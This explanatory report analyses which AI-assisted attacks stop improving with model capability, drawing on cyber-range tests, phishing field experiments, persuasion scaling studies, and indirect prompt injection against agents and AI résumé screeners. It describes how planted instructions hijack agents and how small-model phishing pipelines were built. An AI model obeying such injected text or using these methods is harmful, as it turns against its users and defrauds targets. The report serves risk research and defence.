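# Attacks that weak AI models can already carry out, and what capability thresholds miss

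## What does it mean for an attack to be saturated?

An attack is saturated when using a more capable AI model no longer raises its success rate against a given target. Criminals, spies and security testers use AI models to write deceptive messages, find flaws in software, break into computer networks and plant instructions that hijack other AI systems. Some of these attacks improve as models do, but others work about as well with a small, cheap model as with a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day). Much AI testing and regulation is based on the assumption that danger grows with capability, so it matters which attacks are saturated and how to tell.

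A generic password-reset phishing email warns that an account will soon lock and links to a fake login page. Criminals copied such wording from real notices long before language models existed, and a small model can produce it in seconds. Greater writing skill would add little, because the email is only four plain sentences meant to look automated.

Breaking in through many networked machines does need skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, while two newer OpenAI models got through in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the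 counts at 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a long task on a network with three separately administered parts. The models started on a machine with no login to any part and had to recover the scrambled administrator password of the research division. No human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models a shortcut to protected services. The network was therefore easier than its designers intended, but this does not explain why one model failed and two succeeded.

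### Success as a function of model and target

Let p(c, t) be the probability that an attack succeeds when the attacker uses a model of capability c against a target t, which may be a person, a piece of software or another AI system. For a fixed target, the attack is saturated over any range of c where p stays flat as c increases.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful curve for describing saturation. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) on one scale and treats each score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores climb, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Every model scores near 0 percent on a benchmark that is far too hard and near 100 percent on one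 that is far too easy.

A gain in capability raises the score most in the middle of the S-curve. With α set to 1, a model that moves from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it goes from 38 to 62 percent. The same one-unit gain, starting four units above the difficulty, raises the score from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. One unit is roughly the distance from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 on the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, so models with very different capabilities can get nearly the same score on an easy task.

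Attacks need two more constants. Ho and colleagues note that scores can level off below 100 percent, because some benchmark questions contain errors, and can start above 0, because a guesser gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The same holds for attacks: some targets fall to anybody, and some hold out for reasons unrelated to the attacker's skill. A curve that allows for both is

p(c, t) = g + (L − g) × σ(α(c − d)),

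where d is the difficulty of the target, g is the success rate of an attacker with no useful model and L is the highest rate that any model in the range can reach.

Ho and colleagues admit that treating capability as a single number is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. A model's general rank is therefore only a rough guide to its rank on a particular attack.

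The target also changes with time. An attack on a known software flaw might work 98 times in 100 with every model, then 0 times in 100 once the owner installs the patch. A claim of saturation must therefore name the target, the range of models and the date. The range matters because, in Zero Energy, p is flat between the two Astra models but climbs from 0 to nearly 1 just below them.

### Ceiling, plateau and floor

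A curve can be flat because nearly every attempt already works (a ceiling), because something other than the model limits success (a plateau), or because no attempt succeeds (a floor). The invented figures below give successes per 100 attempts.

| Invented attack | Weak model | Middling model | Frontier model | Cause of the flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in to devices that still have their factory password | 97 | 98 | 98 | Ceiling |
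| Luring staff to a fake login page, where 70 in 100 use a security key the page cannot copy | 30 | 30 | 30 | Plateau |
| Crossing a hardened network | 0 | 0 | 0 | Floor |

In the factory-password attack, an attacker who switches from the weak model to the frontier model gains one success per 100 attempts, and no future model can add more than two or three. Keeping the frontier model away from attackers therefore protects almost nobody, but changing the passwords stops the attack for nearly everyone.

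A better model adds nothing to the fake login page attack either, but 70 of every 100 attempts still fail because of the security keys. If somebody sells a cheap tool that gets around the keys, the success rate could rise to 90% or more for both the weak model and the frontier model. If getting around them takes ingenuity, the first model capable of it will end the plateau without such a tool. It is therefore useful to find out what limits the success rate and who could remove that limit.

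The row of zeros does not show whether the best model failed at the first step or the last, and this problem is worse for long attacks. An older AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. If a single failed step ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 80 percent of the time would complete fewer than one attempt in a thousand (0.8^32 ≈ 0.0008). At 90 percent per step it would complete about 3 in 100, and at 98 percent about half. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this calculation overstates the difficulty, but it shows how steady progress on individual steps can leave the completion rate near zero and then raise it abruptly.

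AISI has seen models begin to succeed on several tests where earlier models scored zero. No model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them. The same model then solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a previously unsolved simulation of an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the earlier zeros that better models made no difference.

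*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new type of model may separate them again. However, the paper's numerical index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models clustered at 30 percent can rate as highly as five clustered at 98 percent. A finding that an attack's results have plateaued therefore needs to include the level at which they plateaued.

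From here on, "saturation" has a slightly wider sense that includes both the ceiling and the plateau, because in both cases a better model no longer helps. It does not include the floor, where a better model has not yet begun to help.

### What counts as evidence of saturation

Evidence that an attack is saturated has to come from a comparison that varies only the attacker model. The target, the attacker's starting information, the number of attempts and the scaffold (the code, tools and procedures built around a model so that it can carry out a task) must all stay the same. Changing any of these can affect the success rate as much as changing the model does.

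Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect examples of gains that did not come from a better underlying model. In one, a technique that spends more computation on each answer brought a small Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters level with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. A tester who used that technique with the small model but gave the large one a plain prompt would see a flat curve caused by the technique.

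The information a model is given can matter even more. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of known software flaws with their published descriptions and 7 percent without them.

Allowing more attempts can hide or reveal a difference between models. If a weak model succeeds on 30 percent of tries and a strong one on 60 percent, their chances of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries are 97 percent and 99.99 percent. The attack is then close to saturated when measured per campaign of ten tries, but not when measured per try. Tries are seldom independent, though, and extra ones can favour the stronger model. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), attacker models wrote probes, small test inputs meant to expose a flaw in a program. GPT-5.4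 exposed flaws in 20 percent of tasks with one probe and in 40 percent with 10 to 20, while weaker attackers levelled off sooner.

Erdem's own experiment comes close to the right design, and its troubles are instructive. He ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server with three weak services, using the same prompt and the same control program throughout. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took over all three services in 85 runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the open-weight qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine.)

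Several problems with the comparison don't appear in the headline rates. An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, which account for all of its failures, so ranking below Flash-Lite, a small model built for low cost, doesn't show that Claude is a worse attacker. Erdem had at first recorded those runs as refusals on safety grounds. He also found that Claude had run at a different randomness setting from the other three models, and that only the Qwen model had kept its full conversation history. GPT-4o-mini reached the 25-step limit in 23 runs, so a higher limit might well have raised its score.

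A small study may find no significant difference between models only because it has too few runs to detect one. With 100 runs per model, Erdem puts the uncertainty at about 10 percentage points either way for success rates near 50 percent. By the usual formula, reliably telling a 90 percent success rate from a 95 percent one takes about 430 runs of each model. The perfect records on Zero Energy are also less exact than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still win 12 out of 12 about one time in twenty.

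Many reports of dangerous small models show only that a weak model is sufficient for an attack at least some of the time, without comparing it with other models. Qwen's 25 full takeovers should worry the owner of a badly configured server, since an attacker who runs the model at home can keep trying other servers. But they do not show saturation, because Flash-Lite achieved 85. Likewise, when a frontier model carries out an attack, we can't tell whether the attack needed one until someone tries it with a weaker model.

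### Why uplift and thresholds depend on the slope

Uplift is the improvement an AI model gives an attacker over a stated baseline, which is the tools, information and models the attacker is assumed to have already. An uplift study usually gives one group access to the model and another the ordinary alternatives, then compares the results. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial of this kind, in which 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges.

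Whether an attack looks saturated can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose an attack succeeds 40 percent of the time without AI, 90 percent with a free small model and 91 percent with a frontier model. The frontier model's uplift is 51 points over no AI but only 1 point over the small model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline of negligible or no AI use. It also separates a higher chance of success from a larger number of attacks and from access to bigger or better-defended victims. A flat p(c, t) shows only that the chance of success is level. Constantin reports, for example, that success on Zero Energy stayed level between the two Astra models while the median cost of a break-in fell from $429 to $168.

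A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in AI companies' own cybersecurity policies, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If a threshold is based on what a new model adds to the resources attackers already have, a saturated attack will not trigger it, however much damage the attack does.

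A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26, counting later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Training computation is a rough proxy for c. Where p(c, t) is steep, a well-placed threshold separates models that can carry out an attack from models that cannot, but where the curve is flat, models on both sides do equally well. California's legislators allowed for that possibility, writing in the law that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary,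 as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

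## Do better models write more effective phishing and persuasion?

Better models probably add little to generic phishing emails, which carry the same text to every recipient. Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to one person, still seems to have room for improvement. In the best field experiment so far, a skilled human writer got more than twice as many clicks as a set of small models. However, none of the phishing studies described here compared clicks on emails from weak and strong models under the same conditions. Experiments on political persuasion did compare models. Larger models changed opinions more, but training and prompting can matter more than size.

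### Generic and tailored emails at one university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They presented the results in August 2026 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference. The emails were part of the university's regular phishing awareness training, and anyone who clicked a link saw a page of security advice.

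The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people but none about the other 3,731. They couldn't tailor emails to the second group, so they split it at random between two generic emails. From the first group, they randomly picked 100 people to receive spear phishing emails written by hand and another 600 to receive one of the generic emails as a control. The remaining 3,310 received spear phishing emails written by AI.

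The researchers adapted one generic email, a password-reset notice, by hand from a template used in earlier training. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three candidates for the other, and the researchers chose an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.

Small open-weight models did all the work for the AI spear phishing. First, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns during training) picked out relevant facts from up to five web pages per person. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters then turned those facts into a profile. Microsoft's Phi-4, also with 14 billion, chose the most suitable sender from a list of invented academics and officials, and a fine-tuned copy of Phi-4 wrote the email. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.)

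| Email | Writer | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Person, from a template | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic | GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored | Local models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored | Phishing researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0 percent rate is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. On that basis, the 10.0 percent becomes 10.4 percent.

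The two generic emails did about equally well. They differed by 0.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.6 points in favour of the human template to 0.9 points in favour of GPT-4o. Czybik and colleagues also cite an earlier trial with about 9,000 recipients at another university, in which generic emails from a language model did as well as those written by people. This is what we would expect if generic phishing is saturated.

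It is not proof, though, because each generic condition used only one email and the two emails had different subjects. A survey invitation may be a weaker lure than a password warning, in which case GPT-4o's writing could have made up for a worse topic. The lure and the audience also affect click rates, which were 5.3 and 7.0 percent in two password-reset campaigns at the same university in 2024.

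### Personal information and the skill to use it

GPT-4o is more capable than any of the four small models in the spear phishing system, but its generic email got little more than a third as many clicks as their tailored ones. In this experiment, information about the recipient, which only the small models had, mattered more than general ability.

But the table exaggerates the advantage. Everyone who received a tailored email had a public profile, while 86 percent of those who received a generic one did not. People with profiles also clicked more often on generic emails, perhaps because more of them used their accounts regularly. The 600 people in the control group allow a fairer comparison. Of the 547 generic emails that reached them, 32 (5.9 percent) led to a click. Tailoring by AI therefore made people about 1.8 times as likely to click, rather than almost three times as likely, as Czybik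 and colleagues report.

The effect also depended on how much text the models had about each person. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with profiles into three groups by the length of the profile the DeepSeek model wrote. The generic column below combines the results of both generic emails.

| Length of profile | Clicks on tailored AI emails | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
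| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Tailoring hardly helped with people who had long profiles. Czybik and colleagues favour the explanation that the models handled long inputs poorly. They compared the words in the source pages, profiles and emails, and found that long inputs led the models to paraphrase more, drop concrete details and drift off the subject, while models given only a few facts put those facts in the email. People with long profiles may instead be harder to fool, but there is little sign that they clicked less on generic emails, although each generic figure comes from fewer than 200 emails.

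If that explanation is right, a more capable model could help, because it takes judgement to pick out of pages of material the one detail that will catch a person's attention. The results for the hand-written emails also suggest this. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote them, spending five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. The researcher had the same web information as the models and used the same invented senders. The sample was small, so the true click rate for these emails could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above what the models achieved.

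So these small models had not reached the limit of what tailored writing can achieve, since a more skilled human writer with the same information available got more people to click. We can't tell which step made the difference. The person read the web pages directly, whereas Phi-4 saw only what a 3-billion-parameter model had extracted and another model had summarised, so useful details could have been lost before Phi-4 began to write.

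Some steps in phishing may need very little ability. When Czybik and colleagues tested models on extracting facts, the smallest often produced nothing useful, the 3-billion-parameter Llama did much better, and larger models added only marginal gains. When choosing a sender, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a valid answer 9 percent of the time, and Phi-4 gave one every time. These tests measured usable output, not clicks, but they suggest that performance on some steps stops improving much beyond a model size that runs on an ordinary computer, even if the writing keeps getting better.

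Czybik and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. They describe the 10 percent as a lower bound on what more advanced models could achieve and the hand-written result as an upper bound. Their evidence that stronger models would do better is a small trial with volunteers, in which ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models did, but they report no click rates from it. The upper bound is also doubtful, since a model could outdo a person who had seven minutes per target.

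### Limits of the Braunschweig experiment

A week before the phishing exercise, the university warned its staff about it and told them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues argue that real attacks would therefore get more clicks. The warning could also have made tailored emails look more effective than they would be elsewhere. Training teaches people to recognise password-reset scams, so warned staff may resist generic emails more than tailored ones.

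The researchers also arranged for the emails to bypass the university's spam filter, though when they ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one. They note that a filter could still have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names.

A more serious problem for the question of saturation is that the email-writing model depended on a stronger one. In early tests, small open-weight models often struggled to write well-structured emails that suited the context, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate fictional people and matching phishing emails, then fine-tuned Phi-4 on them. The 10 percent is therefore the result for a small model trained on a stronger model's output. An attacker could copy this method and would need the stronger model only once, but we can infer little from the result about how a small model would perform without such help.

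Finally, the experiment ended when the victim clicked the link. Whether the victim then types a password into a fake page depends on the page, the security of the account and the victim's second thoughts, and the experiment measured none of these.

### Has AI caught up with human experts?

At Braunschweig the expert clearly beat the AI. A smaller study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, February 2026), reached a different result, and people sometimes take it as proof that AI now equals human experts at spear phishing. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities and randomly divided them into four groups. The click rates were 12 percent for a control email adapted from ordinary spam, 54 percent for both an email by human experts and fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that the researchers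 could check and edit.

For the automated emails, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each participant and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. All the AI-written emails got past ordinary commercial spam filters. The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the study was about phishing, which helps explain why they clicked so much more often than the staff at Braunschweig.

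The two matching figures of 54 percent come from very small groups. The automated emails got 14 clicks from 26 people (53.8 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 35 to 71 percent by the Wilson method, a standard calculation for small samples. The experts' email got 13 clicks from 24 people, with an interval from about 35 to 72 percent. The true difference between the two could be as large as 27 points in either direction. The study therefore found no difference but could have missed a large one, and it does not show that the emails were equally effective. The advantage over the control email is much more certain, at somewhere between 20 and 65 points.

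The expert email was also a weak baseline. The researchers wrote a single message about a research project and sent it to everyone in that group, so it was much less personal than the AI emails. A formatting mistake turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The sample is too small to show that the mistake increased clicks, and the experts' 54 percent click rate could easily have been 40 or 70 percent.

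The participants' explanations fit the finding from Braunschweig that personal information matters. About 40 percent of those who received AI emails and answered the follow-up questions said the personal content had made them trust the message, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group and nobody in the control group. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a similar result from its user study, in which participants rated AI-written spear phishing as more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing. But only the AI-written messages were tailored, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the model from that of the tailoring.

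An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues' *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, seems to show rapid progress. In 2023, its 112 participants received emails offering a Starbucks gift card. An email by GPT-4 got clicks from 30 to 44 percent of recipients, while one the researchers wrote with the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant, got 69 to 79 percent. A version that combined GPT-4 with those rules got 43 to 81 percent, and an existing phishing email got 19 to 28 percent. The results are ranges because 35 participants never answered the follow-up message. The lower figure counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who appeared to be inactive.

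AI went from well behind the experts in the first study to level with them in the second, but much more than the model changed. In 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4 a one-sentence request and sent the same email to everyone in the group. In the later study the AI system researched each person and followed instructions of more than 2,000 characters, which included established persuasion techniques. The human emails also changed. The 2023 expert email included a logo and the participant's name, and the GPT-4 email did not, so even the original gap was not due only to writing.

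Heiding and colleagues also report that 71 percent of the automated emails in the later study needed no editing, compared with 25 percent in 2023. They scored the emails themselves, and all the 2023 percentages are multiples of 25, which suggests that those figures come from very few emails. They say they did not compare models on real participants because the sample was too small to divide further.

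### The Hoxhunt series

The most widely reported evidence that better AI makes better phishing comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares AI-written emails with those of the company's red team, staff who imitate attackers to test defences. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*, the AI emails were 31 percent less effective than the human ones in 2023, 10 percent less in 2024 and 24 percent more effective in March 2025.

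The underlying click rates give a different impression. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) sets them out:

| Date | AI emails | Human emails | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | About 10% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

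The AI emails were no more effective in 2025 than in 2023. They overtook the human emails because the click rate on the human emails fell by almost half. Hoxhunt describes the change as a 55 percent improvement in AI's performance against humans, which matches the sum of AI's 31 percent deficit in 2023 and its 24 percent lead in 2025. It does not mean that AI emails got 55 percent more clicks.

Hoxhunt's interpretation is reasonable if recipients became harder to fool over those two years, for example because of their training. The falling human rate would then measure how much harder the task became, and an AI system that held its click rate steady would have improved. But the human rate could also have fallen because the red team put less effort into its emails or reused old ideas, in which case the AI may not have improved at all. The published rates don't show which happened.

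Even if the improvement was real, it may not have come from the models. The 2023 test used a single prompt to ChatGPT, while the later ones used an AI agent that Hoxhunt had built for spear phishing. Security Buzz's *AI Phishing Agents Now Outsmart Human Red Teams* notes that this made the first test fundamentally different from the others. Hoxhunt also kept refining the agent while moving to newer models. The series therefore shows that a company working on the problem for two years could build a system that beat its own red team, but not how much of the gain an attacker would lose by using an older or smaller model.

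One detail does support the idea that saturation depends on the target. Security Buzz reports that in 2024 AI emails did better than human ones against new users, but worse against people with more than six months of training. By March 2025 AI was ahead in both groups. A test on new users alone would already have shown AI ahead in 2024.

Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in these results. By July 2026, it was selling a phishing-simulation agent that uses "the same models that now beat human red teams", according to its *Fight AI with AI*. That interest is a reason to look at the click rates as well as the headline, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

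### Model size and single persuasive messages

Researchers have run the kind of comparison for political persuasion that is missing for phishing. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models each write three arguments of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720. They then randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read an argument by a model, an argument by a person or nothing, and asked them to rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100.

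Twenty-two of the models were open-weight, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned these on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples so that differences in later training would not obscure the effect of size. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were frontier models at the time.

A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters therefore adds the same 2.9 points as going from 0.7 to 7 billion, but takes ten times as many extra parameters.

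A logarithmic curve has diminishing returns, but it never becomes flat. Hackenburg and colleagues tested curves that could bend further, but these did not fit significantly better. Their statement that frontier models are "barely more persuasive" than much smaller ones relies partly on comparisons between individual models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B, for example, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. Yet the fitted curve predicts a gap of about 4.7 points between a model of that size and one with 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for the two frontier models. Qwen may have been unusually persuasive for its size, or the comparison may have been too imprecise to detect the gap.

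The researchers' better argument for a ceiling is based on why larger models did well. They gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the correct side. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the frontier models already had perfect scores. After they adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Length, readability and the amount of moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

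This suggests that small models failed because their messages were confused or irrelevant, and that once a model could reliably write a competent short argument, being larger gave it little further advantage. The researchers urge caution about this explanation. They had not planned the analysis in advance, and they could not assign the scores at random, so some other quality of larger models may be responsible.

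Size is also only a rough measure of capability. A new model with 7 billion parameters may be much better than an old one with 70 billion, because developers have improved their data and training methods. The study measured the effect of size among models from early 2024, and a flat curve for size would not prove that other kinds of progress had stopped helping.

### Conversation, training and prompting

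Short messages may not reveal what a capable model can do. A later and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants exchanged two to ten messages with a model that was trying to change their mind. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

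GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. When researchers in one of the experiments contacted participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. However, Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that either interaction with an AI or tailoring was much more persuasive than one generic message.

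Larger models were again more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 points, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Computation rose roughly 64,000-fold from the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters, to the largest, xAI's Grok 3. The fitted line predicts a gain of about 7.6 points over that range, so persuasiveness in political conversation did not level off as models grew. Among the open-weight models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way, each tenfold increase added slightly more, 1.83 points.

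Among models with their developers' own post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant), the researchers found no reliable benefit from size. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both are probably much larger. At the frontier, a model's size is therefore a poor guide to its persuasiveness, though size may still matter, because differences in how developers train their models could mask its effect.

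Hackenburg and colleagues also measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about equal size | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of developers' finished models | 0.63 |
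| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

A reward model, a second model that scores possible answers, predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest score. With this help, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which matched or exceeded the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the open-weight models on successful conversations produced no significant gain.

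In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This summary omits that the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. So the small model matched the large one with a large model choosing its words. The Braunschweig system's small email writer had likewise learned from GPT-4o, so neither small model achieved its result entirely on its own.

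The prompt is much easier to copy because it requires no training. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The same prompt made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, because telling them to invent information brought no significant further gain.

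### How far do these results apply to fraud?

Of the findings on political persuasion, the one about competence in short messages applies best to phishing. Political arguments that wander off topic persuade few people, and phishing emails that make no sense get few clicks. A fairly small model can avoid both problems. This is a reason to think that the near-equal click rates for generic emails at Braunschweig were not just a coincidence of the two templates.

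Personalisation added less than half a point to political persuasion but almost doubled clicks on phishing emails at Braunschweig. Knowing someone's age and party may help a model choose a political argument, but the argument remains much the same. Naming a colleague or a current project probably matters more in phishing because it makes the email look like one the recipient would really receive. An experiment on political opinions therefore can't show how well a stronger model would exploit such details.

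Shifting someone's opinion a few points on a 100-point scale is also a different outcome from getting them to click a link, reveal a password or send money. A fraudster may need only one person in a hundred to comply, and an average shift in opinion doesn't show how many people are close to complying.

Scams that build trust over days or weeks, such as romance and investment fraud, rely on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive in conversation, so stronger models may still improve these scams even if they no longer improve short emails. But the participants were paid and had agreed to a discussion, and the researchers doubt that people would keep up long political conversations with an AI outside a study. A scammer has to win the victim's attention first, then remember earlier lies and respond to suspicion. A stronger model might do all of this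 better, but a nine-minute conversation about public policy hardly tests these abilities.

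## Does it take a strong model to write text that hijacks AI agents?

It depends mostly on the agent being attacked. The kind of wording that job applicants copy from the internet can hijack a small or poorly protected model, and a better writer would do little better. That wording almost always fails against the best-defended agents, and the most capable attacker models do far better against them than the rest.

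### How an injection works

An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools, for example by sending email, editing files or buying things. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, hoping to make it act against its user's interests. The attacker can do this without direct access to the agent.

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the day's email. The software gives the model one long text containing the developer's rules, the user's request and, once the agent has opened the inbox, the emails. The model chooses its next step based on the whole text. If a stranger's email contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may mistake it for part of the job, and because the agent can also forward and delete email, it can carry the order out. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in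 the Wild*, trace the problem to the way many applications combine trusted instructions and outside content in the same stretch of ordinary language, with no reliable way to keep them apart.

Developers can train a model to ignore hijacking instructions, screen the content it reads, or require the user's approval before it acts. Some developers do all three and some do none, so some agents are much harder to hijack than others.

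### Hidden instructions in résumés

Some job applicants hide instructions to AI screening software in their résumés, where a human recruiter won't see them. Akdemir and Levy, who both work at the job site Indeed, describe examples from the site in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*. Many of the applicants used stock phrases that circulate online, which makes this a commodity attack, meaning one that uses widely available text against many targets.

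Akdemir and Levy had Google's Gemini 2.5 write ten new strings modelled on the real ones, then edited them by hand. They added each string to the résumés in 50 applicant-job pairs. An OpenAI model scored the résumés against a total of 485 employer requirements, on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4. An attack succeeded if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount. The researchers tried five models in 24 set-ups, which differed in how the prompt presented the résumé, whether it warned of manipulation and what form the answer took.

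| Target model | Success across all set-ups | Strings that worked in its weakest set-up | Strings that worked in its strongest set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 49% | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| o3-mini | 21% | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

All ten strings worked on GPT-4.1-mini in its weakest set-up, so a cleverer writer could not have raised the count. None worked in its strongest set-up, so changing the prompt could be enough to stop all ten. The most effective defence overall was to mark the résumé as untrusted and surround it with warnings that it contained an attack.

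Between these extremes, wording mattered a good deal. Across all models and set-ups, the best string worked in 47 percent of tests and the worst in 8 percent. The string closest to the phrases in real résumés worked in 17 percent, so better wording could make such phrases much more effective. But the study can't show how much a stronger attacker model would add, because all ten strings came from one model and two editors. Success also meant only a detectable improvement in the scores, which may not have been enough to get an applicant an interview.

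### Hidden instructions on the web

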